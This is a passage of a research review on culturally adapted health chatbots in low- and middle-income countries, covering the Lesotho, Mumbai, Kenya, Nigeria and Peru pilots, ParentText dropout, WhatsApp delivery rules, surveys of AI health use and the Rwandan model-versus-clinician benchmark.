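Of the 41 women recruited for that first study, 16 could download the app, and only eight kept using it on their own phones. On the other eight phones, the app ran out of memory or froze the handset. The team lent tablets to the remaining 25 women.

A later trial, *Change in sexual and reproductive health knowledge among young women* (2024), had the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 172 women who enrolled, 20 had phones with enough memory for the app, and eight used it on their phones. The researchers had already turned away 174 women whose smartphones did not run Android and 64 who had no smartphone, although surveys had suggested that 94% of Lesotho's young adults use smartphones. Making the app work offline spared women the cost of data but created a storage problem, largely because the download had to include the speech synthesiser.

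The trial tested women's knowledge before and after each topic. Correct answers about folic acid rose from 45% to 72%, and answers about family planning from about 85% to 90%. Scores on healthy eating barely changed. There was no comparison group, and many women never took the second test. About 80 women answered the first folic acid questions and 31 answered the second, so the improvement may partly reflect which women stayed. The family planning test is weaker still because all 11 of its true-or-false statements were true, so a woman who ticked "true" every time would get full marks.

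The adaptation fell short in the healthy eating topic, which only 15 of the 76 women who chose it finished. In the trial's preprint, Nkabane-Nkholongo and colleagues suggest this may be because most of the foods used as examples were unavailable or expensive locally. The team had taken great care over the hair, uniform and gestures, but apparently not over the food, which Resnicow also lists as a surface feature.

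Nkabane-Nkholongo, Mpata-Mokgatle and colleagues (2024) surveyed 138 of the trial's users for *Usability and Acceptability of a Conversational Agent Health Education App* and found that 96% agreed the app was culturally appropriate and easy to share with family or community members. The survey put both qualities in a single statement, so it did not measure them separately. Almost two-thirds of respondents were students.

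### How Myna's chatbot works

The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health organisation in Mumbai, built a chatbot for women in a poor migrant neighbourhood. Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025) studied an early version, which ran on a web page and used a preview of OpenAI's GPT-4, in *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* The title, roughly "Does family planning happen after marriage?", is in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters that the women preferred for chatting.

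When a woman typed a question, a language model first corrected the spelling and translated it into English. The software then searched a library of vetted medical documents for the passages closest in meaning to the question and gave them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The team had instructed the model to answer as an Indian woman gynaecologist with more than 25 years' experience, and not to prescribe medicines. Finally, the software replaced medical terms with local ones from a dictionary and simplified the wording.

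The team had first tried fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the team's own questions and answers, but the results were poor for the cost. A dictionary is also much easier to correct, since staff can add a word as soon as they notice users don't understand the old one.

The current version, Myna Bolo, runs on WhatsApp in English, Hindi, Hinglish and Marathi. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) reports that it combines retrieval with intent detection, which tries to work out what the user wants, and can pass a question to a human expert. Women using the early version were frustrated when it told them to see a doctor, because they were using it for lack of anyone else to ask. The foundation responded by offering a phone or video consultation with a doctor.

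### Euphemism, Hinglish and marriage

Deva and colleagues analysed 2,118 questions and answers from late December 2023 to mid-March 2024. They also held two focus groups with the women and read the messages in which the foundation's doctors and developers discussed the chatbot's mistakes.

The chatbot made many mistakes by taking people literally. A woman who asked "baccha kyu nahi rukta" wanted to know why she couldn't get pregnant, but the chatbot thought she was asking why a baby wouldn't stop crying. It also confused two similar verbs, *rokna* and *rukna*, in a question where the choice of verb distinguished abortion from miscarriage. Women in the neighbourhood used the English word "abortion" for both. Deva and colleagues think this has reduced the stigma of choosing an abortion, but it makes it hard to tell whether the person asking has had an abortion or a miscarriage. The chatbot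 also received "cooperate T" for *Copper-T*, a contraceptive coil. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of another chatbot, participants said "after marriage" when they meant pregnancy.

A doctor objected to a reply describing a contraceptive sponge because the Hindi phrase for "is put in" was too explicit, and she suggested the word for "use" instead. Early replies addressed women with the informal *tu* instead of the respectful *aap*. Others were too formal, with a phrase for "doctor" that few people would recognise.

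The translation step probably caused some of these errors, because it discarded the original wording before the model composed an answer. Models have improved greatly since 2023 and would probably read Hinglish better now, but that would not solve every problem. A newly married woman said her family was pressing her to have children before she was ready and asked what to do. The chatbot recognized that she didn't want to get pregnant and listed contraceptives, but it offered no help with her family. Another woman asked whether condoms cause HIV. The answer began with "Yes" and then said that condoms protect against it, so anyone who read only the first word would have had the myth confirmed.

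All 18 women in the study's table of participants were married and had reached at least tenth grade, so the study provides little evidence about unmarried women, who have more to lose by asking about sex. Myna Bolo's wording is now meant to accommodate them. When a user says her period is late, the chatbot suggests a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", without asking whether she is sexually active. This wording lowered its score on an American benchmark. It is tactful, but an inexperienced girl might not realise that the advice applies to her.

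### Pilots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria

The Frontier Technologies Hub, a UK-funded programme that helps organisations test new technology, has supported four health chatbots since 2016. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) brings together what the teams learned.

Language was a problem in both Nigeria and Peru. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, tested a WhatsApp chatbot about childhood vaccines with around 25 people in Lagos in June 2024. Some people in the target group could not read English well enough to use it. Its AI character was called Kemi, a Yoruba name that didn't suit users from other parts of the country. In Peru, the chatbot Avatr supported women after breast cancer surgery. The team looked for a language model that could converse well in Quechua or Aymara but found none. Available models had been trained on so little text in these languages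 that the team feared inaccurate or toxic replies, so Avatr stayed in Spanish.

Voice and pictures helped where reading was difficult. Avatr could send clinic-approved photographs, such as one of a sensible portion of meat, and videos of the clinic's doctors answering common questions. Even so, two patients needed a carer to operate the phone. In Nigeria, the company mDoc found that people disliked long, technical messages from its wellness coach, Kem, so it shortened the replies and gave Kem a more outgoing personality. It also began testing spoken questions, because some people who struggle to type already dictate messages in other apps.

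Trust depended partly on privacy. Many young Kenyans used a chatbot called Nena because they wanted information about sex without facing a health worker. Nena could direct them to a nearby clinic and sent 1,119 referrals, but the pilot did not record anyone using a referral. Privacy can also make advice less local. In *Breaking barriers*, a South African study of an HIV prevention chatbot, the chatbot did not collect users' locations, so it could not tell them where to get preventive medicine.

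The teams learned much less about cost. Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues write that the pilots produced few insights into long-term financing. One of the few cost figures comes from the Lesotho trial, where the researchers bought 20 tablets at $111 each and lent them out in turn, at about $14 per participant, excluding the cost of staff to hand them out and collect them. mDoc offered a menu service for basic phones, and several teams used WhatsApp so that people didn't have to install another app.

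The Avatr project set out to improve care in remote areas. Its team could not secure a partnership with the public institutions that serve Peru's poorest people, so the project ran with patients of a clinic in Lima instead.

### A chatbot for community health workers

Some chatbots are adapted for workers who already know the local families. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on WhatsApp for ASHAs, India's community health workers. The chatbot uses an LLM, and human experts help when the model can't answer. The researchers, from Microsoft Research, Cornell University and the Indian non-profit Khushi Baby, interviewed workers and their supervisors and studied the chatbot's logs.

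The workers valued having a private place to ask basic or sensitive questions that they were reluctant to ask a supervisor. The taboo concerned rank as well as sex, since a worker may not want her supervisor to know what she doesn't know. Supervisors wrote answers to questions the chatbot couldn't handle, and some worried about the extra work and being held responsible for what they wrote.

Having a health worker relay the chatbot's advice to the family removes some cultural risks, because she can leave out or reword a suggestion that would offend the mother-in-law. But workers tended to treat ASHABot as an authority, so they might also pass on its mistakes, and their own reputation could make those mistakes more believable.

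### Which changes were deep

The table sorts the changes by Resnicow's distinction between surface and deep adaptation.

| Chatbot | Surface changes | Deep changes | What still did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nthabi, Lesotho | Nurse's uniform, braids, gestures, idioms, serial story | Advice on sex without a nurse's disapproval | English speech, expensive foods, phone memory |
| Myna's chatbot, India | Hinglish, local words, respectful address | Alternatives for women whose religion forbids surgery; family planning as a shared duty | Pressure from relatives, cost of care |
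| Nena, Kenya | Language and style worked out with young people | Sexual pleasure as well as disease prevention | Menus that limited what users could ask |
| Avatr, Peru | Peruvian Spanish, pictures, doctors' videos | None reported | No Quechua or Aymara |
| Kem, Nigeria | Plain words, outgoing personality, spoken questions | None reported | Limits on typed answers, which later versions eased |
| HelpMum's chatbot, Nigeria | Local character | Answers to parents' fears about vaccines | Thin information on side effects, English only |

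Deva and colleagues treat language as surface structure and stigma as deep structure, but euphemisms involve both. Their examples show that a dictionary needs both kinds of knowledge, because nobody can interpret "after marriage" without knowing what women may say in front of whom.

### The risk of stereotyping

Adapting a chatbot to a group requires assumptions about its members that can be wrong for any one of them. In Lesotho, some people liked Nthabi's braids, while one official wanted her to have a short African hairstyle. Myna's standing instructions described its users as underserved Indian women who might lack detailed knowledge of biology. That probably made early replies easier to follow, but the women's questions grew more complex as they used the chatbot, and continuing to assume they knew little would soon have become patronising.

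A woman asked what to eat while recovering from sterilisation, and the chatbot's list included lentils, paneer, chicken, fish, kiwi and walnuts. All are available in Mumbai, but the advice did not take into account whether she was vegetarian or could afford them. Guessing her diet from a Hindu or Muslim name would be worse, since many Hindus eat meat.

Peters and colleagues suggested that chatbots should assume less and ask more. Myna's chatbot asked questions, but few women replied. When one woman wanted to know why she wasn't getting pregnant, it asked about her periods, weight and thyroid. She said she didn't have that information and asked it to explain the possible reasons. Deva and colleagues classified only nine of the 2,118 messages as follow-ups. The women were paid to produce questions, so they may have had less reason to continue than someone with a pressing problem. Silence can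 also be customary. *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (2025), a study of maternal health chatbots whose title means "There are no questions", found that families often consented on women's behalf and that women were reluctant to ask anything. It recommends treating silence as a form of engagement.

As a compromise, a chatbot can give a short general answer first and then ask one question that would change it, such as whether the user eats meat, so users who don't reply still have advice they can use.

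### When custom and medical advice conflict

If a chatbot contradicts a custom, the user may stop listening or get into trouble at home, but a chatbot that goes along with the custom may endorse something harmful. Deva and colleagues propose that chatbots leave harmless practices alone, present evidence against harmful ones without insulting those who follow them, and build on customs that agree with medicine. They also propose that chatbots always acknowledge the user's concern and suggest talking to a doctor and a community leader.

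The rule works well in many cases. When a user asked what to do if her religion forbade surgery, the chatbot listed condoms, pills and other options and warned that some natural methods were less reliable. When asked how to make sure of having a boy, it said that no method was guaranteed and that popular techniques had no scientific basis.

The meaning of "harmless" is less clear. A herb may have no documented harms only because nobody has studied it. The belief that a menstruating woman is impure causes no disease, but it can keep her out of the kitchen or the temple. Medical consensus is also disputed in India, where the government supports Ayurveda, homeopathy and other traditional systems through a dedicated ministry. Deva and colleagues count only evidence-based medicine as consensus, which is defensible, though some users would disagree.

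Referring women to a community leader is the weakest part of the rule. The leader may be the one who enforces the custom, and a woman who confides in him loses the privacy that brought her to the chatbot. Chatbots can also misstate religious positions. Myna's chatbot told a user that Islam permits both temporary contraception and permanent methods such as vasectomy. Deva and colleagues considered the reply diplomatic, but many Muslim scholars accept only reversible contraception unless there is a medical reason for sterilisation. It would be safer to reply that scholars differ and give the medical facts about each method.

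A chatbot should also push a recommendation harder when the medical case for it is stronger. In *Socheton* (2025), a study of a reproductive health tool, participants were disappointed when a health worker recommended menstrual cups in place of homemade cloth pads. They agreed that cups were good products, but only if the family accepted and understood them. Clean, dry cloth is safe, so there is little reason to start a family quarrel over switching to cups. But if a pregnant woman is bleeding heavily, a chatbot should urge her to get help even if her husband hasn't agreed.

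People find these conversations difficult too. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes Indian community health workers who practised family planning calls with AI playing the client. When the client worried about who would look after her children during a sterilisation, most workers offered general reassurance instead of helping her plan. Some challenged the preference for sons by pointing out that the next baby might be another girl. That argument may persuade a family to stop at two daughters, but it relies on the idea that a girl is a disappointment. Myna's chatbot gives a clearer message, that both partners are responsible for family planning. Deva and colleagues advise developers to acknowledge existing gender roles while saying that these roles can change.

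### Builders as their own judges

Most of these accounts come from people who built the chatbot or paid for it. The researchers who adapted Nthabi also ran its focus groups, survey and trial. Members of Myna's staff co-wrote the Mumbai study, and the Hub's report covers its own projects. A builder's interest can affect how it interprets results. In *how a chatbot builds womens agency*, the Indian non-profit ARMMAN reports that 20% of about 500 women in a WhatsApp pilot asked a question without encouragement. It takes this as a sign of unmet demand, although the other 80% did not.

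Users may also rate a chatbot highly out of politeness to people who have lent them a tablet or pay their wages. Women testing Myna's chatbot rated its replies so consistently highly that the ratings were of little use, and none wrote a comment in the feedback box. The 96% approval of Nthabi deserves similar caution.

None of the projects randomly assigned people to an adapted or an unadapted version. Avatr's team monitored a control group of patients who did not use the chatbot, but the Hub's report gives no figures for the difference, and that comparison would test the chatbot rather than its adaptation. Nena offers the closest thing to a test of adaptation. When it had only health content, 27% of users came back (644 of 2,421). After the team added material on sexual pleasure, which young Kenyans had asked for, 49% came back (1,204 of 2,445). The two groups used Nena at different times,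 so publicity or word of mouth may explain some of the increase.

The builders' reports of failure are more reliable than their reports of success, because they had little to gain from inventing failures. Myna's doctors and developers recorded many of the chatbot's mistakes in everyday messages to one another, with the woman's original question beside the wrong answer. These messages are better evidence of cultural misalignment than satisfaction scores, though they don't reveal how many women received wrong answers that nobody noticed.

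## How long people keep using health chatbots

Between August 2021 and January 2022, 1,293 parents and other caregivers in Jamaica, Malaysia and the Philippines signed up for ParentText, a chatbot that gives advice on raising children without violence. The programme was meant to last 38 days, but the median participant used it for two days and completed one module. Klapow, Zinser and colleagues combined the usage records with interviews to find out why people left so soon (*Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, 2026).

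### Enrolment and effective access

ParentText is a scripted chatbot based on Parenting for Lifelong Health, a set of group courses from South Africa that teach parents to praise their children, spend time with them, set rules and cope with stress. UNICEF ran the pilots with governments and local organisations over WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and SMS. Parents joined one of three tracks, depending on their child's age. Each track had 19 to 24 modules, and parents received three messages a day. Nobody paid them to finish modules, and no researcher contacted them if they stopped.

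| | Jamaica | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 1,114 | 82 | 97 |
| Still active on day 3 | 49.0% | 67.9% | 37.3% |
| Still active on day 7 | 18.9% | 51.3% | 13.3% |
| Still active on day 14 | 7.8% | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| Still active on day 30 | 1.2% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| Average modules completed | 1.34 | 4.04 | 2.40 |

Digital health programmes usually report how many people enrolled. Klapow and colleagues propose also reporting effective access, the number of people who stay long enough to get more than nominal exposure to the programme. The ParentText pilots enrolled 1,293 families, but 93.8% of participants completed less than a quarter of the content, which leaves about 80 families with effective access.

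The second figure depends on the cutoff. Nobody has established how much of ParentText a parent needs to benefit, so the researchers set a deliberately low cutoff of a quarter. Some parents may have stopped early because they already had the help they wanted. The researchers can't rule this out, but they doubt that it explains most of the dropout, because the programme was a course to be taken in order and the people they interviewed gave practical reasons for stopping. Some people also came back. One analysis excluded participants whose first and last replies were more than 38 days apart. Judging by the sample sizes, there were 127 of them, or about one in ten.

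The two-day figure is approximate. It is the time between a person's first and last reply, including any days of silence, so it can overstate use. In *A Digital Parenting Intervention With Intimate Partner Violence Prevention Content*, an earlier pilot of ParentText, Jamaican users spent an average of 27 days in the programme but interacted with the chatbot on only about five. The measure can also understate use, because a parent who reads every message but never presses a button counts as having left.

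The pooled results mostly reflect Jamaica, where 86% of participants lived. Retention was much higher in Malaysia, but the 82 participants there were employees of the government's family development board or people who had taken its programmes before, and trainers from the same ministry recruited them. Employees have more reason to keep answering when their employer is running the pilot. The Filipino participants were low-income families who received cash transfers and signed up through the welfare department. Some may have enrolled because refusing seemed unwise.

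The study did not include a rich country. People in rich countries also abandon health apps quickly, so the records can't show whether parents in LMICs leave sooner than parents elsewhere, or whether poverty contributed to their leaving. The researchers argue that people with little time and unpredictable days are the most likely to drop out, but they had too little information on income or digital skills to test this.

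### How an interruption became the end

The chatbot was hard to return to after a break. Participants said it timed out after about 15 to 20 minutes, so it no longer connected a later reply to the question. One Filipino participant who had this problem said that "it tells me that it does not understand what I said". Another had to go back to the beginning each time.

Even users who replied promptly had to type what the script expected. Alternative phrasing, a spelling mistake or a missing apostrophe could produce an error message. The chatbot moved on to new content every day whether or not users had finished the old, so someone who gave up and returned the next evening would be behind, with three more messages waiting. Many of the messages were long blocks of text with several bullet points. A Malaysian parent said of the morning message, "when we are rushing…we just ignore it".

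If a parent waits even longer to reply, the platform's rules limit what the chatbot can send to bring her back. Together, these small faults made it hard for parents to resume after missing one reply. Parents with jobs, several children or a shared phone were the most likely to miss one.

The researchers' panel proposed 29 changes and rated 20 of them highly feasible. The changes include one message a day instead of three, series of two to four days that each work towards a goal, progress at the user's own pace, and reminders in a form the platform allows. The researchers have since put some of them into randomised trials in South Africa and Malaysia.

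### WhatsApp's 24-hour rule

On WhatsApp, an organisation can send ordinary messages to a user only within 24 hours of that user's last message. After that, it can send only template messages that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, has approved in advance. The rule discourages spam, but it also limits what a chatbot can send to people who have stopped writing to it.

In *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints*, Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues (2026) analysed 98,607 messages from a WhatsApp chatbot to 3,696 mothers. They work at HelpMum, the Nigerian organisation that tested a vaccine chatbot in Lagos. More than a fifth of the messages never arrived. None of the 35,500 ordinary messages sent within 24 hours of a mother's last message failed, but the failure rate jumped by 93 percentage points at the 24-hour mark.

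One of the lost messages was an offer to speak with a medical professional. Each week the chatbot sent a pregnancy guide as an approved template, which could go out at any time. About a second later it sent the offer as an ordinary message with Yes and No buttons, which WhatsApp rejects if the recipient has not written in the past 24 hours. Most mothers had not, and the offer reached about 0.3% of them. A mother could therefore receive weekly guides for months without learning that she could talk to a medical professional.

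Adepoju and colleagues estimate that sending the offer as a template would reach 81 to 87 of every 100 such mothers. Waiting for the mother to write would reach about 17, and asking her to press a button first about 12. These estimates assume that Meta would approve the template and that it would arrive as reliably as existing ones. They cover only whether the offer arrives, so it is unknown how many mothers would accept it.

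At published rates for Nigeria of 0.67 to 1.01 US cents per template message, a daily reminder for 38 days would cost 25 to 38 cents per person. Since October 2026, Meta has also charged for ordinary replies beyond the first 1,000 a month, so heavier use now costs the operator more. Users pay separately for data.

Complaints from some ParentText participants suggest that more reminders might annoy people into leaving. In the Nigerian data, opting out did not rise with the number of messages. But those records cover only mothers who were still in contact when the researchers exported them, so they exclude anyone who had already left in irritation. Ignoring a chatbot is also easier than opting out, so opt-outs may undercount the people who stopped using it.

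### One cultural barrier out of 23

To decide what to fix, Klapow and colleagues convened a panel of six people, who reviewed the usage data and interview extracts and listed 23 barriers. Only one was explicitly about culture. The panel found the shapeless cartoon figures in the videos and comics dull and unsuited to some cultures. The other barriers included message length, confusing menus and the 24-hour limit.

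Design probably mattered more than culture here. Use fell sharply within two weeks in both Jamaica and the Philippines, despite different languages and ways of recruiting people. Parents who were interviewed valued the content. Most participants also left before opening more than one or two modules, so the content of later modules can't have put them off.

The method was also likely to miss cultural problems. The panel consisted of a programme manager, ParentText's project manager, a trainer, the specialist who led the chatbot's technology, and two researchers. No parent from the pilots took part. The team had decided beforehand to change mainly the chatbot's structure and to leave the content alone unless it had to, so it would tend to find structural problems.

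The interview evidence was also limited. Nine Filipinos took part, as did nine of the 26 Malaysians the team contacted. In Malaysia, the interviewers were officers of the board that had helped run the pilot. Jamaica had 86% of the pilot's participants, but no parent there gave an interview, so its account comes from the lead implementer. People who leave on the first day are also hard to find afterwards, and those who are interviewed may not give their real reasons. A mother whose husband disliked a phone telling them how to discipline their son might politely say she had no time.

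The panel's sorting of the barriers could also hide cultural causes. It classed messages that simply praised parents as a structural barrier because users almost never replied to them. This might be a cultural problem, since how people take praise from a stranger, let alone from software, varies with local manners. But praise got the fewest replies in all three countries, and a message saying "well done" gives people little to reply to. The panel also treated the chatbot's limit of one child at a time as a missing feature, though the limit reflects an assumption about family size too.

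In the records, compared with parents of babies, parents of children aged two to nine had 2.24 times the odds of having left by day 7, and parents of teenagers had 1.78 times the odds. This may be because parents of babies are at home more and want more advice, or because families hold firmer views about how to discipline a nine-year-old than about how to soothe an infant. Researchers could check these explanations by looking at which message people received just before they stopped replying.

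The count of one in 23 is weak evidence about how much culture mattered, because the panel did not rank the barriers. In an unranked list, a barrier that drove away 500 people would count the same as one that irritated five. The researchers also described the pilots' adaptation as only surface-level. Local partners reviewed the examples and terms, translated the text and tested it with users. Since every participant got this version, the records can't show whether deeper adaptation would have kept more of them.

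### What a language model would change

ParentText could not interpret anything its writers had not anticipated. An LLM would immediately fix some of ParentText's faults but not others.

| Fault in ParentText | Would an LLM remove it? | Simpler repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replies had to match the script | Mostly | Accept common misspellings and slang |
| Users couldn't choose a topic or switch between children | Mostly | A main menu with these options |
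| Late replies lost their place | Only if the software keeps the earlier conversation | Remove the timeout |
| Three long messages a day | No, and it might write longer ones | One short message a day |
| New content arrived before the old was finished | No | Let users set the pace |
| Messages came at inconvenient times | No | Let users choose the time |
| Few ways to contact silent users | No | Approved templates |

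The panel rated language processing as hard to add, which looks dated now that Myna's chatbot and ASHABot in India run on LLMs over WhatsApp. But the repairs in the last column take little work, and none of them requires an LLM.

There is some direct evidence that people write more to a chatbot that understands them better. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal health chatbot in India that uses an LLM to write answers from vetted guidelines. In a WhatsApp pilot that was still running at the time of the paper, a health-technology company randomly assigned users either to this chatbot or to its existing one, which matches each message to one of a fixed set of purposes. Over 14 days, people assigned to the LLM chatbot sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages. Their messages were also more likely to include details of their own situation, which a chatbot needs to give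 advice that fits.

Most of the gain came from active users sending more messages. They sent an average of 5.32 to the LLM chatbot and 3.59 to the older one, a ratio of 1.48. The remaining difference implies that only about 6% more people became active. An LLM can't do much for someone who never replies to the first message. Two weeks is too short to tell whether users will keep sending more messages.

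*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week study of a nutrition chatbot in which use declined steadily in every group. A version whose messages an LLM had rephrased did no better than the basic one. People with the full set of LLM features used the chatbot on significantly more days, but the researchers had also promoted one of those features, and no other measure of use differed significantly. Better wording is probably not enough to keep people using a chatbot once they have lost the habit.

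### Who is online, and on whose phone

The ParentText records cover only people who already had access to a phone and a connection, and many people have neither. In 2026, 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries, according to the UN agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). Only 57% of people aged ten or over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. Worldwide, lack of signal explains little of why people are offline, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network.

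GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimates in *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) that 65% of women in LMICs used mobile internet in 2025 and that women were 12% less likely than men to use it. The estimates are based on face-to-face surveys of more than 16,000 people in 14 LMICs and on modelling for the others. The gap varies greatly by region.

| Region | Women who own a phone | Women who use mobile internet | How much less likely women are than men to use it |
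|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 72% | 35% | 26% |
| South Asia | 76% | 51% | 25% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 81% | 56% | 15% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 94% | 87% | 4% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 85% | 77% | 1% |

All three ParentText countries are in regions where the gender gap is 4% or less, and 81% of the participants were women. Many more women would never receive the first message of a similar programme in rural Pakistan or Mali. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of women online has risen since 2017, but the number offline has also risen, from 211 million to 226 million, because the population has grown faster than access.

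Phone sharing is harder to measure. Neither ITU's nor GSMA's headline figures count the people who use somebody else's phone. GSMA estimates that 383 million women in LMICs don't own a phone, and some of them presumably borrow a husband's or a daughter's. Borrowing makes ParentText's faults worse, because a woman who gets the phone for half an hour in the evening can't reply within 20 minutes of a morning message. Sharing also distorts usage logs, in which each account counts as one person. A couple who take turns look like one frequent user, and a woman whose son took the phone back looks like someone who lost interest. Klapow and colleagues mention shared devices as an obstacle but had no data on how many participants used one.

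### Asking ChatGPT instead

Many people who would never sign up for a health programme already ask a general-purpose chatbot about their health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that a quarter of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users ask about healthcare each week, and over 40 million do so every day. These headline figures are worldwide and don't show use in LMICs separately.

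Survey data suggest that interest is at least as strong in LMICs as in rich countries. Researchers led by the City University of New York surveyed 31,000 adults in 30 countries online in August and September 2025. More than 75% of respondents in India, Pakistan, Indonesia and China said they would be likely to accept health information generated by AI, compared with fewer than half in the United Kingdom, France, Japan and several other rich countries (CUNY SPH, *Digital health literacy higher in lower-income countries, 30-country survey finds*, 2026). The survey measured willingness, and people who say they would accept this information may not rely on it when a child is ill.

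The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed about 16,000 people online in 16 countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, in February and March 2026. On average, 35% used AI to manage their health, according to Gulf Today's *UAE residents have deep faith in nation's doctors, healthcare facilities* (2026), but that average includes rich countries. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of American adults had asked an AI chatbot for health information in the past year.

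Online surveys make poorer countries look better than they are. Nearly everybody in Sweden could answer one, but in Nigeria or Pakistan the respondents come from the more connected part of the population, and weighting by age or education only partly corrects for this. This bias may partly explain why the 30-country survey found that digital health literacy is highest in LMICs. The researchers offer a different explanation, that social media has become a main way to get health information in many of these countries.

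*Use of generative AI for health among urban youth in Pakistan* (Mashhood, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a single LMIC. Of 1,240 people aged 18 to 30, 69% had used generative AI for health, and 96% of those had used ChatGPT. Most users asked about physical symptoms, and about half asked about mental health. More than half felt more comfortable asking AI a sensitive question than asking a doctor. Young people in this group had mostly skipped purpose-built services. Asked separately about other digital health tools, only 3% of respondents named health chatbots alone.

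The 69% figure describes a small, privileged group. The researchers recruited through Instagram, WhatsApp, influencers and universities, and more than half of the respondents used generative AI every day. Comparisons within the group are still informative. Women's odds of using AI for health were 1.57 times men's, after adjustment for health conditions, trust in AI and other factors. Women in South Asia are a quarter less likely than men to be online, but those who are online may have more use than men for a private adviser.

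Far less is known about Africa. A review of research into how people use AI for health information included only one study conducted in an African country, according to *Access before literacy*, a commentary on the review. That study surveyed Nigerian university students recruited online.

None of these surveys measured how long people keep using an assistant, but this may matter less for an assistant than for a course like ParentText, which does little good if nobody attends. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a rash needs a doctor can get everything she needs from one reply and not come back for a month. She also starts the conversation herself, so rules about follow-up messages aren't an obstacle. But nobody writes to her when she stops asking, whereas a pregnancy service can remind a woman of an antenatal visit she didn't know she needed, provided its messages arrive.

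## Testing language models against local knowledge and standards

Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash may act on its first reply, so that reply has to be correct and possible to follow where she lives. Researchers can test this without patients by using a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a scoring method. Two such tests seem to disagree. In Rwanda, language models not built for the country outscored local doctors and nurses, even on understanding of local context. In India, a chatbot built for women in Mumbai scored poorly on an American benchmark, which the researchers blamed for the low score.

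### Questions from Rwandan health workers

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used questions from 101 community health workers in four districts. The workers attended one-day workshops on how to describe a case, where they learned to give the patient's symptoms, age and sex, any relevant history, what they thought was wrong, what they had done and what they wanted to know. They then recorded questions by voice in Kinyarwanda over three weeks, on phones the project supplied. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings because they were inaudible, incomplete or not in the required form.

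The remaining 5,609 questions lean towards subjects that people can discuss openly. Malaria accounts for 1,133 and maternal and newborn health for 802, but adolescent and sexual health for only 215 and gender-based violence for 72.

Fourteen general practitioners (GPs) with two to five years' experience and six senior nurses wrote answers to the questions as if they were staffing a remote advice service. Five models answered the same questions: Google's Gemini 2 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, and the medical model Meditron-70B. Six senior Rwandan doctors then scored the answers to a random sample of 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm, clear communication and understanding of local context. Two doctors scored each answer separately and discussed any scores more than a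 point apart. The team dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not agree.

In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron 3.99. All five significantly outscored the clinicians. Gemini outscored the GPs by an average of 0.83 points and by at least 0.38 on every measure.

### Why Rwandan doctors lost on local context

Gemini scored higher than Rwandan doctors on understanding of the local context, but the evaluators could score only what an answer contained, not what its writer knew. A GP who writes "refer her to the health centre today" may know from years of experience which cases the local health centre can treat, but the answer doesn't include that knowledge. A model that writes three paragraphs on the health centre, mosquito nets and the rainy season gives the evaluator more local detail to reward. The measure also combines regional,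 cultural and practical factors, so a high score doesn't show that the models knew anything about Rwandan families.

Rutunda and colleagues report that evaluators seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones. The GPs scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. The clinicians had little reason to write more, because the project paid a flat $5.43 per answer to GPs and $3.80 to nurses, and 20 people wrote 5,422 answers, about 270 each. Evaluators impressed by a thorough answer may also have scored it higher on the other measures.

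The result is still useful. Brief answers can leave out things a patient needs, and the clinicians scored lowest on family planning, at 3.42 for GPs and 3.24 for nurses. A patient's realistic alternative to a chatbot may well be a tired doctor on the phone. The study shows that models write fuller advice than clinicians paid by the answer, but not that they know more about local medicine.

### What Kinyarwanda costs

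The doctors scored answers to 105 of the questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output in that language was unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English but still beat the clinicians. The questions differed between the two languages, so part of this small gap may be due to chance.

Using the models in Kinyarwanda also costs more than in English, because companies charge by the token. Tokens are the pieces into which software splits text before a model processes it, and they come from a fixed list of letter strings that are common in the training text. An ordinary English word such as "fever" is usually a single token, but the Kinyarwanda word *umuriro* is much rarer in that text and may be split into several. The models' answers had a similar number of words in both languages but averaged 30% more tokens in Kinyarwanda (1,173) than in English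 (905).

An answer cost 0.35 US cents on average in English and 0.44 in Kinyarwanda. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question on 240 working days a year, the 14.4 million answers would cost about $50,400 in English and $63,400 in Kinyarwanda, a difference of roughly $13,000. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that having doctors assess every answer would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid them.

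Translating each question into English first would avoid some of the extra tokens, but meaning can be lost in that step, as it was in the early version of Myna's chatbot. The Rwandan team had professional linguists check its translations. They made no changes to 586 of the 2,784 translations from a local translation tool, compared with 2,711 of about 2,825 from GPT-4o.

### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

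OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and doctors wrote a separate rubric for each one. A criterion is worth between -10 and +10 points, and another language model checks whether the chatbot's reply meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total.

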